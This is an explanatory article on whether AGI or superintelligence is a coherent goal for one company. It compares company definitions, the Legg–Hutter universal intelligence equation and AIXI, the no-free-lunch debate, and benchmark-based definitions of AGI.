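# Whether artificial general intelligence or superintelligence is a coherent goal for one company

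## What companies mean by AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that roughly matches people across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), usually means AI that far exceeds people, or even large groups of experts, across virtually all tasks. Definitions differ in ways that matter. Several companies have declared one or the other their goal. Researchers and the companies themselves disagree about whether either goal is definite enough for one firm to pursue, recognise and reach, or whether capability will end up spread across specialised systems, personal agents and rival firms.

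### Narrow and general systems

A narrow, or specialised, system does one kind of task. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played only chess. A general system handles many unrelated tasks. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, pointed out to Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026) that breadth is separate from skill. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

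The current debate is mostly about general-purpose models, which are single trained models that people use for programming, medical questions, translation and much else. Developers build them in two stages. In the first, pre-training, a neural network learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, told Dwarkesh Patel in a November 2025 interview (*Ilya Sutskever*) that pre-training is appealing because nobody has to decide what the model should study. He said that the model studies everything, and that more pre-training makes it better at nearly everything at once.

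Post-training comes afterwards, and much of it is reinforcement learning. The model works on a problem, perhaps through thousands of steps, a grader scores the result, and the training procedure uses the score to make the steps behind a good result more likely. Developers do have to choose the problems at this stage, and Sutskever suspects that they often take ideas from the public tests they want their models to do well on. That would help explain why models of the time could excel at competitive programming but, when asked to fix a bug, bring back another they had just fixed.

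An agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps by operating software, searching the web, running code and correcting itself. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can lay out a printed circuit board and draft a tax return from a wage form, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026). *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists other recent achievements of AI systems, including: a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under an outside force, a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers, the conversion of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. Astra is less reliable at longer office work. It scored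 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a test of multi-step workflows, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

### Where the term came from

The researchers who first adopted the term AGI meant it partly as a complaint. Ben Goertzel, one of those researchers, told Musser that in the 1990s, a lean time for AI research, people thought anyone who talked about building thinking machines was "a nutcase". In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, said projects like Deep Blue had convinced some researchers that their colleagues were training computers for single tasks and losing sight of the broadly capable machine they had set out to build. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI then, remembers the term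 as a pejorative that divided the field into people doing meaningful work and people wasting their time on games, though some of the work on games later helped the whole field.

Sutskever goes further, arguing that the term AGI exists mainly because people wanted an opposite to "narrow AI", and much less because it describes an end state of intelligence. Pre-training then seemed to deliver that opposite, since it improved every ability together. Combined, the two ideas suggest a system that can already do everything, which he thinks goes too far, because a human being would not be an AGI by that standard. People have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge, and they learn on the job. He therefore pictures a superintelligence as closer to a brilliant fifteen-year-old who knows rather little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor.

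The term AGI can still refer to something real even though it was coined in protest. But its origin explains why it came with no account of how much generality would be enough, and why people could keep changing the answer. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a machine that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and tell a joke. Robots still struggled with doorknobs and laundry, and by Mitchell's account, common definitions stopped including physical tasks. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then of whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

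### What six companies say they are building

OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), restated in April that the company's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and added the goal of putting "truly general AI" into as many hands as possible. Euronews (2026) interpreted the document as a step back from AGI, which had been central to the charter and was now one part of a broad rollout. OpenAI often rewords its mission, as *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) documents.

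The latest shift came on 30 November 2026 when, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and company president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the statement commits OpenAI to favoring a competitive field over a race with a single winner. The company also wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control.

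On its website, Google DeepMind describes AI, "and ultimately" AGI, as the source of a great transformation. Its mission line, on the page for *Finding humour in AI*, does not mention AGI; the stated aim is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity. Its researchers define the terms more precisely. Genewein and colleagues use AGI for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and ASI for one that outperforms large groups of experts at virtually everything. In their example, an ASI would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and would take perhaps a tenth of the time.

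Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tends to avoid both terms. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, the company describes its mission as seeing the world safely through the transition to transformative AI. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has preferred the term "powerful AI".

Safe Superintelligence says it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and it planned to build that directly, without the distraction of product cycles. When Patel asked whether that was still the plan, Sutskever answered "Maybe". He now saw more value in letting the public encounter powerful AI early. By late August 2026, the company had raised $7 billion and had not yet revealed its product, though Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that it might do so soon.

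In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025), Mark Zuckerberg set the goal of giving everyone a superintelligence that helps them pursue their own aims. He restated this goal in an August 2026 essay, where he denied that there is any such thing as "a singular benevolent superintelligence", according to PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg’s Essay Says the Future of AI Is Personal Superintelligence*. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, rejected talk of a race to AGI in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025). He proposed systems with limited autonomy that are superhuman mainly within particular fields, such as medical diagnosis.

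These are different goals, and achieving one would not necessarily achieve another. A system that diagnosed every disease better than any physician and did nothing else would satisfy Suleyman. Genewein and colleagues would not count it as an ASI, because they exclude systems that are superhuman in only one domain, such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Sutskever's brilliant beginner could be a success for Safe Superintelligence and still not meet OpenAI's charter definition at release, since it would not yet outperform people at most jobs. And one enormously powerful system directed by one firm could meet the DeepMind researchers' definition of ASI while being close to the outcome that Zuckerberg warns against.

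Some companies aim to build the technology themselves, while others aim to make its arrival go well. Safe Superintelligence has the first kind of goal and fails unless it builds its product itself. OpenAI and Anthropic have missions of the second kind. OpenAI states in its charter that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve that outcome. A company can hold such a mission without assuming that it will be first or that there will be only one winner.

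### Coherent, achievable, desirable

People arguing about these goals often conflate whether a goal is coherent, whether anyone can achieve it, and whether anyone should try. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, was disputing that the goal is coherent when she told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural. Sutskever was doubting that it can be achieved when he told Patel that current methods would make some progress and then stall, and that nobody yet knew how to build the real thing. OpenAI's November statement is about whether anyone should try.

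A goal can be coherent but impossible to achieve. Genewein and colleagues describe an ideal agent called AIXI, which has an exact mathematical definition but which no computer can ever run. A company can also produce valuable things while pursuing a muddled goal, so the rapid progress of AI is not, by itself, evidence that AGI is well defined.

Yet an argument about one of these matters often depends on an answer to another. PYMNTS reports Zuckerberg's warning that a single business holding superintelligence would out-compete everyone else. That warning makes sense only if a business could hold superintelligence, though his remark about a singular superintelligence sounds like a denial that it could exist. Similarly, OpenAI's proposal to limit how far superintelligence exceeds people depends on some way of measuring the gap. The company suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a language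 model predicts text, alongside other evaluations, and according to NDTV Profit it regards perplexity as its closest approximation to a model's IQ. If no single scale of that sort tracks what people mean by intelligence, the limit will be hard to state, however desirable it is.

### What coherence requires

AGI or superintelligence is a coherent goal for one company only if someone can define it, people can recognise when it has arrived, it is one thing rather than several, and one company can reach it and keep it.

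The definition of AGI need not be sharp. Genewein and colleagues treat intelligence as a continuum and don't fix the exact point at which AGI begins, because a large and clear difference between AGI and ASI is enough for their purposes. That seems right as far as it goes, since people can set out to build a tall building without agreeing on the height at which buildings become tall. Rival definitions would be a bigger problem if they ranked the same systems in different orders, because a step towards AGI in one sense could then be a step away from it in another. Arseny Moskvichev, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, said in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025) that AGI is so poorly defined that there is no roadmap to it and no reliable way to tell when someone has reached it.

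When OpenAI launched Astra, people disagreed about whether its launch marked the arrival of AGI. Brockman told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, left users to judge for themselves, and closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Days earlier, Altman had called AGI "a very poorly defined term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. Goertzel tried the model and found that it did only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI arrived with the first language models. Better measurements of Astra would not settle this disagreement, because these people also disagree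 about what the measurements are supposed to show.

Test scores have the same weakness. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar game-like environments with no instructions, and human testers solve essentially all of them. Business Standard reported that Astra scored 99.9 per cent in a setup that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7 per cent in the standard setup, which wipes that memory. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, said that even the higher score did not prove AGI, because the environments are closed and bound by rules, unlike the world.

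Whether AGI is one thing depends partly on how abilities grow. If they improve together, a developer can work on generality itself. If each needs its own training, "AGI" is shorthand for a very long list of abilities, and different firms may reasonably work on different parts of it. Gopnik thinks that some abilities conflict, as in young children, who learn fast and flexibly but whose rapidly changing minds make them poor long-term planners. In Sutskever's account, pre-training improved nearly every ability, while reinforcement learning mainly improves those that developers choose to train, which gives some support to each view. Even a model with every ability would need some advantage over a collection of specialists, or there would be little reason to build it. It is also not obvious what would make the result a single system, since Genewein and colleagues allow one ASI to consist of millions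 of instances working in parallel.

Whether one company can reach the goal and hold it depends more on markets and rivals than on the nature of intelligence. Even if AGI were clearly defined, every leading firm could reach it within the same few months. That would not make AGI a foolish goal, since two manufacturers can both sensibly build airliners, but it would undo any plan that relied on being the only company to have it. Sutskever, who runs the company with the most singular goal of the six, thinks it most likely that several such AIs will appear at roughly the same time.

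## Whether general intelligence has a formal definition

At least one definition of general intelligence is exact. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) distills informal definitions from psychologists and AI researchers into one idea, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expresses that idea as an equation. Shane Legg went on to co-found DeepMind, and he and Hutter both co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, the Google DeepMind report that uses the equation to describe what lies beyond human-level AI. If the equation works, at least one of the companies has a goal with a mathematical basis.

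### The equation

In this set-up, an agent is anything that chooses actions, whether a program or a person pressing buttons. An environment is anything that responds to each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the money is the reward. If the coins are fair, the player does best by always guessing one head, but if they are heavily biased, an intelligent player notices after some rounds and changes the guess. Legg and Hutter think that almost any game, puzzle or test can be described this way, because the rule for assigning rewards can encode almost any goal.

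The equation is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. No environment may give more than 1 in total, so V always lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity. Σ means adding up the products for all of the infinitely many environments that a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance. The total, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

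Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates something. A string of a trillion zeros is simple because a very short program can print it. A record of a trillion coin tosses is almost certainly complex, because no program much shorter than the record itself is likely to print it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight in the sum, so an environment that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of less than a millionth.

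Some such weighting is necessary because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally and still give a finite total. Legg and Hutter chose simplicity because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The rule 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, where k is the position in the sequence, produces the same four numbers and then 58. Intelligence tests treat 10 as the correct answer, which Legg and Hutter take as a sign that a preference for simple explanations is part of what people mean by intelligence.

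Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it can only play chess, a single, fairly complex environment with a small weight. It ranks below a crude program that records which actions have tended to bring rewards and usually repeats the best one. That program would be hopeless at chess, but it can exploit a little of the structure in almost any environment. Breadth counts for far more than depth in this measure, which doesn't account for usefulness.

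### The agent with the highest score

AIXI, an agent Hutter had already described, gets the highest possible score. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis about the one it is in, and gives simpler environments a higher probability. After each observation, it raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted what happened and lowers the rest. It then considers every course of action, calculates the average reward of each across its hypotheses, and takes the first step of the best one. AIXI needs no separate rule for exploration, because an action that reveals something useful also raises the reward it can expect later.

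No computer can run AIXI because no program can calculate K in general. Finding the shortest program for something requires ruling out all the shorter ones, but some of those run forever, and no general method can tell which. Even if K were available, averaging over every possible future would be far beyond any real machine. The measure has the same problem with K. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) describe it as only asymptotically computable, meaning that a calculation can approach the true value but never reach it, and they acknowledge that this makes a practical test hard to build.

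Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI also cannot represent a world that contains itself or a rival of the same kind, because it considers only computable environments and is not itself computable. A recent extension of the theory allows for such rivals. The original version describes one agent superior to everything else in its world, which is not obviously a good model of several companies with similar systems.

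### Aiming at an endpoint that nobody can reach

Genewein and colleagues use the equation to draw a line that ends at AIXI, which they also call Universal AI. AGI is a region somewhere along the line, and ASI is a region much further on. They say that their use of the score is "not literal", and they never calculate it for a real system. They use the line to show that "more intelligent" can have a meaning far above the human level, and that there is room for further progress. Some theoretical algorithms get closer to AIXI as they receive more computing power, although the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for each further step of the same size.

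An unreachable endpoint does not by itself make a target useless. Engineers spent two centuries making heat engines more efficient, even though thermodynamics sets a limit that none of their engines can reach. Genewein and colleagues make a similar comparison, noting that thermodynamics does not immediately provide a recipe for a modern combustion engine. But an engineer can measure the efficiency of this year's engine and compare it with last year's, whereas nobody can calculate Υ for GPT-6 Astra.

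Legg and Hutter suggest estimating their measure of intelligence by generating programs at random, using each as a test environment, and weighting the results by program length. The shortest programs would contribute most of the score, so the test would consist largely of tiny artificial puzzles. A company whose model scored higher on them would have evidence of progress in some sense, but little assurance that the model had become better at practical work such as drafting tax returns.

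Legg and Hutter also did not know where a human being would fall on this scale. Because much of the brain is devoted to processing information from human senses, they wondered whether people would score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms. The equation therefore does not specify where AGI begins. Genewein and colleagues place both AGI and ASI by comparing them with people, and a company could use this comparison, much more than the mathematics, to recognise either.

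The best agent on average is also not the best agent for a particular environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to be a passenger in a car driven by AIXI, which would begin with no knowledge of roads. A driving system that starts with such knowledge would do better on Earth and worse in most other environments. Genewein and colleagues accept a version of this point. They write that a more specialised algorithm may beat AIXI on any given set of tests, and that AIXI is sure to pull ahead only as the set becomes broader. They also suggest that one could limit the measure to tasks of present or future human interest. A strict limit would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal, and someone would have to decide which tasks to include.

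The theory lends some support to perplexity, the text-prediction measure that OpenAI suggested for its proposed limit on superintelligence, because prediction is the core of AIXI. Genewein and colleagues argue that training a huge model to predict internet text can be seen as a resource-limited approximation of AIXI's way of predicting everything. Legg and Hutter had considered a closely related test, text compression, in which the best programs of the time needed about 1.5 bits per character and people needed about 1. They doubted that a powerful compressor would easily become a general-purpose AI, and they wrote elsewhere in the paper that success in the real world takes "more than an insightful spectator". Perplexity might therefore measure only the predictive half of universal intelligence and miss how well a system acts.

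### The no-free-lunch theorem

Some critics think the whole direction is a mistake because no learner can be good at everything. They support this with the no-free-lunch theorems, a family of mathematical results from the 1990s, mostly by David Wolpert.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the theorems with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Suppose someone has tried six kinds, found them all nasty, and must predict whether the other two are nasty too. The untried kinds could turn out in four ways, and the table shows how many of the two predictions would be right in each case.

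| Truth about the two untried kinds | Predict nasty, nasty | Predict tasty, tasty | Predict nasty, tasty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasty, nasty | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Nasty, tasty | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Tasty, nasty | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tasty, tasty | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If all situations are equally likely, every predictor is right half the time on average, which is no better than guessing. This holds even after six nasty bowls in a row, when any sensible person would expect a seventh. More features and more data don't change the result because, as *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains, every situation that suits a predictor has an inverse in which it does correspondingly badly, and the two cancel out.

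*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that a goal for the field must be feasible, consistent and open to assessment. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is one of its four authors. The paper concludes that any definition of AGI covering literally every computable task fails on feasibility, because no single algorithm works best for every problem. Its table of failed definitions lists universal intelligence as "not feasible". The paper restates the argument in terms of energy. A system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a finite set should do better on that set.

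Legg and Hutter had answered the first part of this argument in 2007. The theorem depends on giving every possible problem the same weight, but their measure halves the weight with each added bit of complexity, so an agent that looks for simple patterns gains more than it loses. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) goes further and calls the theorem's assumption, that any observation is equally likely at any point, absurd when applied to the real world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report a similar criticism, that equal weighting amounts to assuming a universe in which learning is impossible because past observations give no information about the next one.

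There is also evidence that real problems have structure that a general learner can use. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) notes that at most one in 512 random strings can be shortened by ten bits or more, whereas real datasets compress a great deal. In the paper's experiments, networks designed for images learned to predict well from tables of data about airline delays and clicks on advertisements, arranged as pictures, although neighbouring "pixels" were unrelated. GPT-3 favoured simpler sequences of numbers, and larger versions favoured them more strongly. Even untrained networks with random settings had the same tendency. This would help explain why one type of network has taken over tasks that used to need separate designs for images, speech and text.

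Wolpert replied to such critics that some algorithms do better in practice, but that anyone who relies on one must justify the belief that the world suits it. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) describes the issue as one of alignment between a learner and the real distribution of problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that equal weighting is also an assumption, and that Wolpert never justified it. They keep a weaker result that does not need this assumption. Any procedure that learns from data alone will fail in some situation where another procedure succeeds, so every learner must favour some kinds of world over others. No learner can therefore be best everywhere, but one that is good at medicine, law and engineering needs only a bias that suits all three.

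The energy argument does not follow from the no-free-lunch theorem. It assumes that a general system must divide its effort evenly and that learning one task does not help with another. Under Legg and Hutter's weights, an even split would be wasteful, because environments beyond a certain complexity add almost nothing to the total. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves a stronger result for a closely related version of the measure. A computable agent can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by storing in a table what AIXI would do for a large enough number of steps. The table would be enormous and nobody knows how to fill it in, so Goldfeder and colleagues may well be right that very high scores are out of reach in practice. But that is a judgement about engineering, and the theorem does not establish it.

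### Simple in which language?

The replies to the no-free-lunch theorem all give more weight to simple environments, which requires a way to decide what is simple. If simplicity is measured by the length of a program, it depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter measure program length on a "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program, but there are infinitely many such machines to choose from.

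The choice of reference machine usually hardly matters. Any reference machine can imitate any other with a translator program, so switching machines changes a string's complexity by at most the translator's length. If the string's shortest program is a billion bits long, a few hundred more are trivial. In the intelligence measure, however, complexity is an exponent, so a difference of two bits changes a weight by a factor of four, and ten bits by a factor of about a thousand.

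A simple example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose there are only three environments, whose shortest programs are one, two and three bits long. Their weights are then 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. On a second machine, the shortest program for the first environment is three bits long and the one for the third is one bit long, so their weights swap.

| Agent | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Total with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | Total with weights 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 |
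|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.525 | 0.2625 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4875 | 0.7125 |

Agent A is much more intelligent than agent B on the first machine and much less intelligent on the second, although neither agent has changed. If two different companies had built A and B, each could truthfully claim to be ahead.

Leike and Hutter showed that no agent can be good enough to make the choice of machine irrelevant across all computable environments. With only the three environments, an agent that scored 0.95 in each would beat both agents under any weights. But for any two agents that behave differently somewhere, there is a computable environment that leads them to the point where their actions differ, then gives the first agent full reward forever and the second none. Some environments of this kind favor each agent, even one that does nothing, so no agent does at least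 as well as another in every environment and better in at least one.

Leike and Hutter then considered how bad the effects of an unlucky choice of machine could be. They constructed a machine on which the simplest environments include a trap, in which an agent that departs from a certain routine never gets any reward again. A version of AIXI that starts with this machine's definition of simplicity will keep to the routine as long as it gets a little reward, and so never finds out that the trap does not exist. Measured using an ordinary machine, its score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. Any computable agent can also score close to the maximum if the machine is chosen to suit it. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective". Their conclusion carries some weight because Hutter is one of the measure's inventors.

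These machines are contrived, as Leike and Hutter acknowledge. In 2007, Legg and Hutter conceded that rankings of agents can change with the machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. They may be right, but nobody has managed to say which machines are natural. One proposal was to rank machines by how easily they imitate one another, but no stable ranking of this kind exists. Another is to accept only machines with a short translator to some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard.

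*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason to give simpler environments more weight. Whoever is right, the equation gives a definite ranking only after someone has decided how much each environment counts, and companies that serve programmers, hospitals or film studios have no reason to agree on that.

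### General or universal

In December 2025 two leading researchers argued in public about whether general intelligence exists. LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, called the concept "complete BS" on a podcast (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

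Goldfeder and colleagues summarise Hassabis's argument as the claim that the brain is general in the way a computer is, in that it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. This is weaker than universal intelligence, which requires an agent to do well across all computable environments. In their paper, which appeared two months after the exchange, they reply that people can do neither, since real brains have limited time, memory and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They argue that people feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

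Taken literally, Hassabis's condition would count machines as intelligent that nobody considers so, because a very simple program with unlimited time and memory could try every possible solution to a problem until one worked. LeCun's side sets a test that nothing finite could pass, so it is unsurprising that people fail it.

But Hassabis has the stronger argument on whether there is something to aim at. The human brain exists, so a system with the same breadth is possible in principle, whatever it is called. Goldfeder and colleagues do not deny that people can learn a wide range of remarkable things, but they object to using the word "general" in a definition based on human abilities. They say the word matters because a field that mistakes human abilities for all abilities may settle for imitating people. Their objection is a reason to choose a wider goal or a different name, but it does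 not make the narrower goal incoherent.

### How efficiently a system learns

A brain needs much less time and data than a program that tries everything, and François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, built his definition of intelligence around that difference. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which Goldfeder and colleagues quote, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills across some range of tasks. The calculation accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how far the new tasks differ from those it has encountered before.

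Suppose two programs reach the same standard at an unfamiliar board game, one after 50 games and the other after five million. By Chollet's measure, the first is more intelligent if both began with equal knowledge, but it would score low if its designers had built in the winning strategy. Deep Blue would also score low, because its programmers supplied most of its skill.

Legg and Hutter's measure also partly reflects how quickly an agent learns, since a slow learner misses rewards in the meantime. But they said explicitly that they did not care how an agent achieves its results, and would accept an absurdly large table of stored answers if it worked. A company could therefore choose different research depending on which of the two measures it used. Training a model on millions of examples of office work, for instance, may raise its performance over many environments without improving its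 ability to learn something new. Sutskever's brilliant fifteen-year-old is close to Chollet's idea of intelligence, while the definition in OpenAI's charter is about skill, however the system acquired it.

Chollet's measure is easier to apply than universal intelligence, because a tester can give a system a new task and see how much practice it needs. This is harder with a model trained on much of the internet, because testers can't easily establish how much relevant practice it has had. The measure also leaves open which tasks to include. Chollet recommends measuring progress against human intelligence, which he regards as general only "in a limited sense". Goldfeder and colleagues adopt his emphasis on learning for their own proposed goal, superhuman adaptable intelligence, but they define it as speed at learning any useful task, without using humans as the standard. They leave "useful"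 undefined, though they suggest economic value or social agreement as possible criteria, so two companies could adopt their goal and still disagree about which system was closer to it.

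## Definitions that compare AI with people, work and profit

Most people who want a definition they can apply compare machines with human beings rather than use mathematics. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces the term AGI to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that rival the human brain and could take over almost any operation that needs human intelligence. Later definitions differ in which people they compare the machine with and which tasks both should have to do. AGI already exists under some of these definitions and is years away under others. For several years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology also depended on how AGI was defined.

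### Outperforming people at work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd takes this to mean that employers would prefer the system to a person for almost any job. Writing in 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra, he thought that AI had clearly not met this standard.

One advantage of the definition is that employers make such judgements every day. But the charter doesn't specify how to count "most" work. A system might handle most of the tasks in every office and still be unable to do any one job from start to finish. The list of valuable work also changes as machines improve. Once software translates documents for almost nothing, translation makes up less of the work that people pay for, and the tasks that software can't do make up more. A company could therefore keep automating work while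 the target moved further away, unless someone fixed the list on a particular date. But if the list were fixed in 1800, self-driving tractors and harvesters would meet the definition by outperforming people at most of the work, and nobody would call them generally intelligent.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) separates general intelligence from economic value, because narrow technologies such as the iPhone can generate billions of dollars without being generally intelligent. The paper uses the term "Replacement AI" for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people, whereas its definition of AGI requires no physical skills. A company with excellent language models and poor robots could meet that definition and still be far from meeting OpenAI's, because so much paid work is physical.

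### Which people?

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind led by Meredith Ringel Morris proposed replacing the single threshold for AGI with a grid. *Levels of AGI* ranks a system by the range of tasks it can do and how well it does them. By Todd's account, a "competent AGI" matches the median skilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks, an "expert AGI" reaches the 90th percentile, and a superintelligent one outperforms everyone. The tasks include metacognitive ones, such as judging how likely one's own answer is to be right. A 2025 update rated the systems of the time as "emerging", the level below competent.

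The grid lets a company report progress without claiming to have reached its goal, but its ratings depend heavily on what "skilled" means. Genewein and colleagues equate the grid's "competent AGI" with what they call AGI, a system at about the median level of people in general today. Most adults can't program at all, so a model that writes one short working script does better than the median adult, but to do better than the median professional programmer, it has to find faults in large programs that other people wrote. Comparison with ordinary people sets a low standard for specialist work and a surprisingly high one for some everyday work. Todd's list of things that AI still did worse than almost anyone included organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, and running a vending machine while someone tries to cheat it.

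Burnell and colleagues, including Shane Legg, propose another comparison group, a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. The people and the AI systems would take the same tests of ten faculties, such as attention, learning, reasoning and social cognition. Each system would get a profile showing what share of the people it beat on each faculty.

They describe a system that scores above the median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample. It would beat half the people on each faculty, but not the same half each time, and very few individuals would do as well. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten (½ to the tenth power). People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which raises the share, but it would still be only one in eleven if every pair of faculties had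 a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed the usual bell curve. A company that adopted this standard would be aiming well above a typical educated adult.

Burnell and colleagues don't say where on these profiles AGI begins. They call for further scrutiny before anyone draws conclusions, even about a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties. They also found large gaps in the existing tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, so nobody can yet produce a full profile.

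### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI with mental abilities at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and turn this into a score on which 100 per cent means AGI. Although they rarely agree on much in this field, Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, and Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic about language models, are both among the paper's 33 authors.

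The score follows the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over a century by giving people many kinds of mental test and finding which scores rise and fall together. Most major clinical intelligence tests now draw on it. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the score with a version of the theory that has sixteen broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues kept ten and dropped six, most of which involve movement or senses such as touch and smell.

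Each ability counts for 10 points. Many of the tests are easy for people, such as saying whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread, identifying which of several shapes is a rotated copy of the first, and describing the main conflict in a film that the tester showed the weekend before.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
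| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models are now old, but *A minimal dynamical model* still used scores from this table in November 2026. Adam Khoja, one of the 33 authors, forecast in Khoja and Hiscott (2025), *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, a 50 per cent chance that a model will score at least 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030.

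A high total can hide a serious weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 per cent with no ability to store new memories. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an average lets exceptional strength in one ability hide the complete absence of another. Hendrycks and colleagues also compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, which is hard to reconcile with adding up points. But scoring a system by its weakest ability would give both models in the table zero, and so would not show two years of progress.

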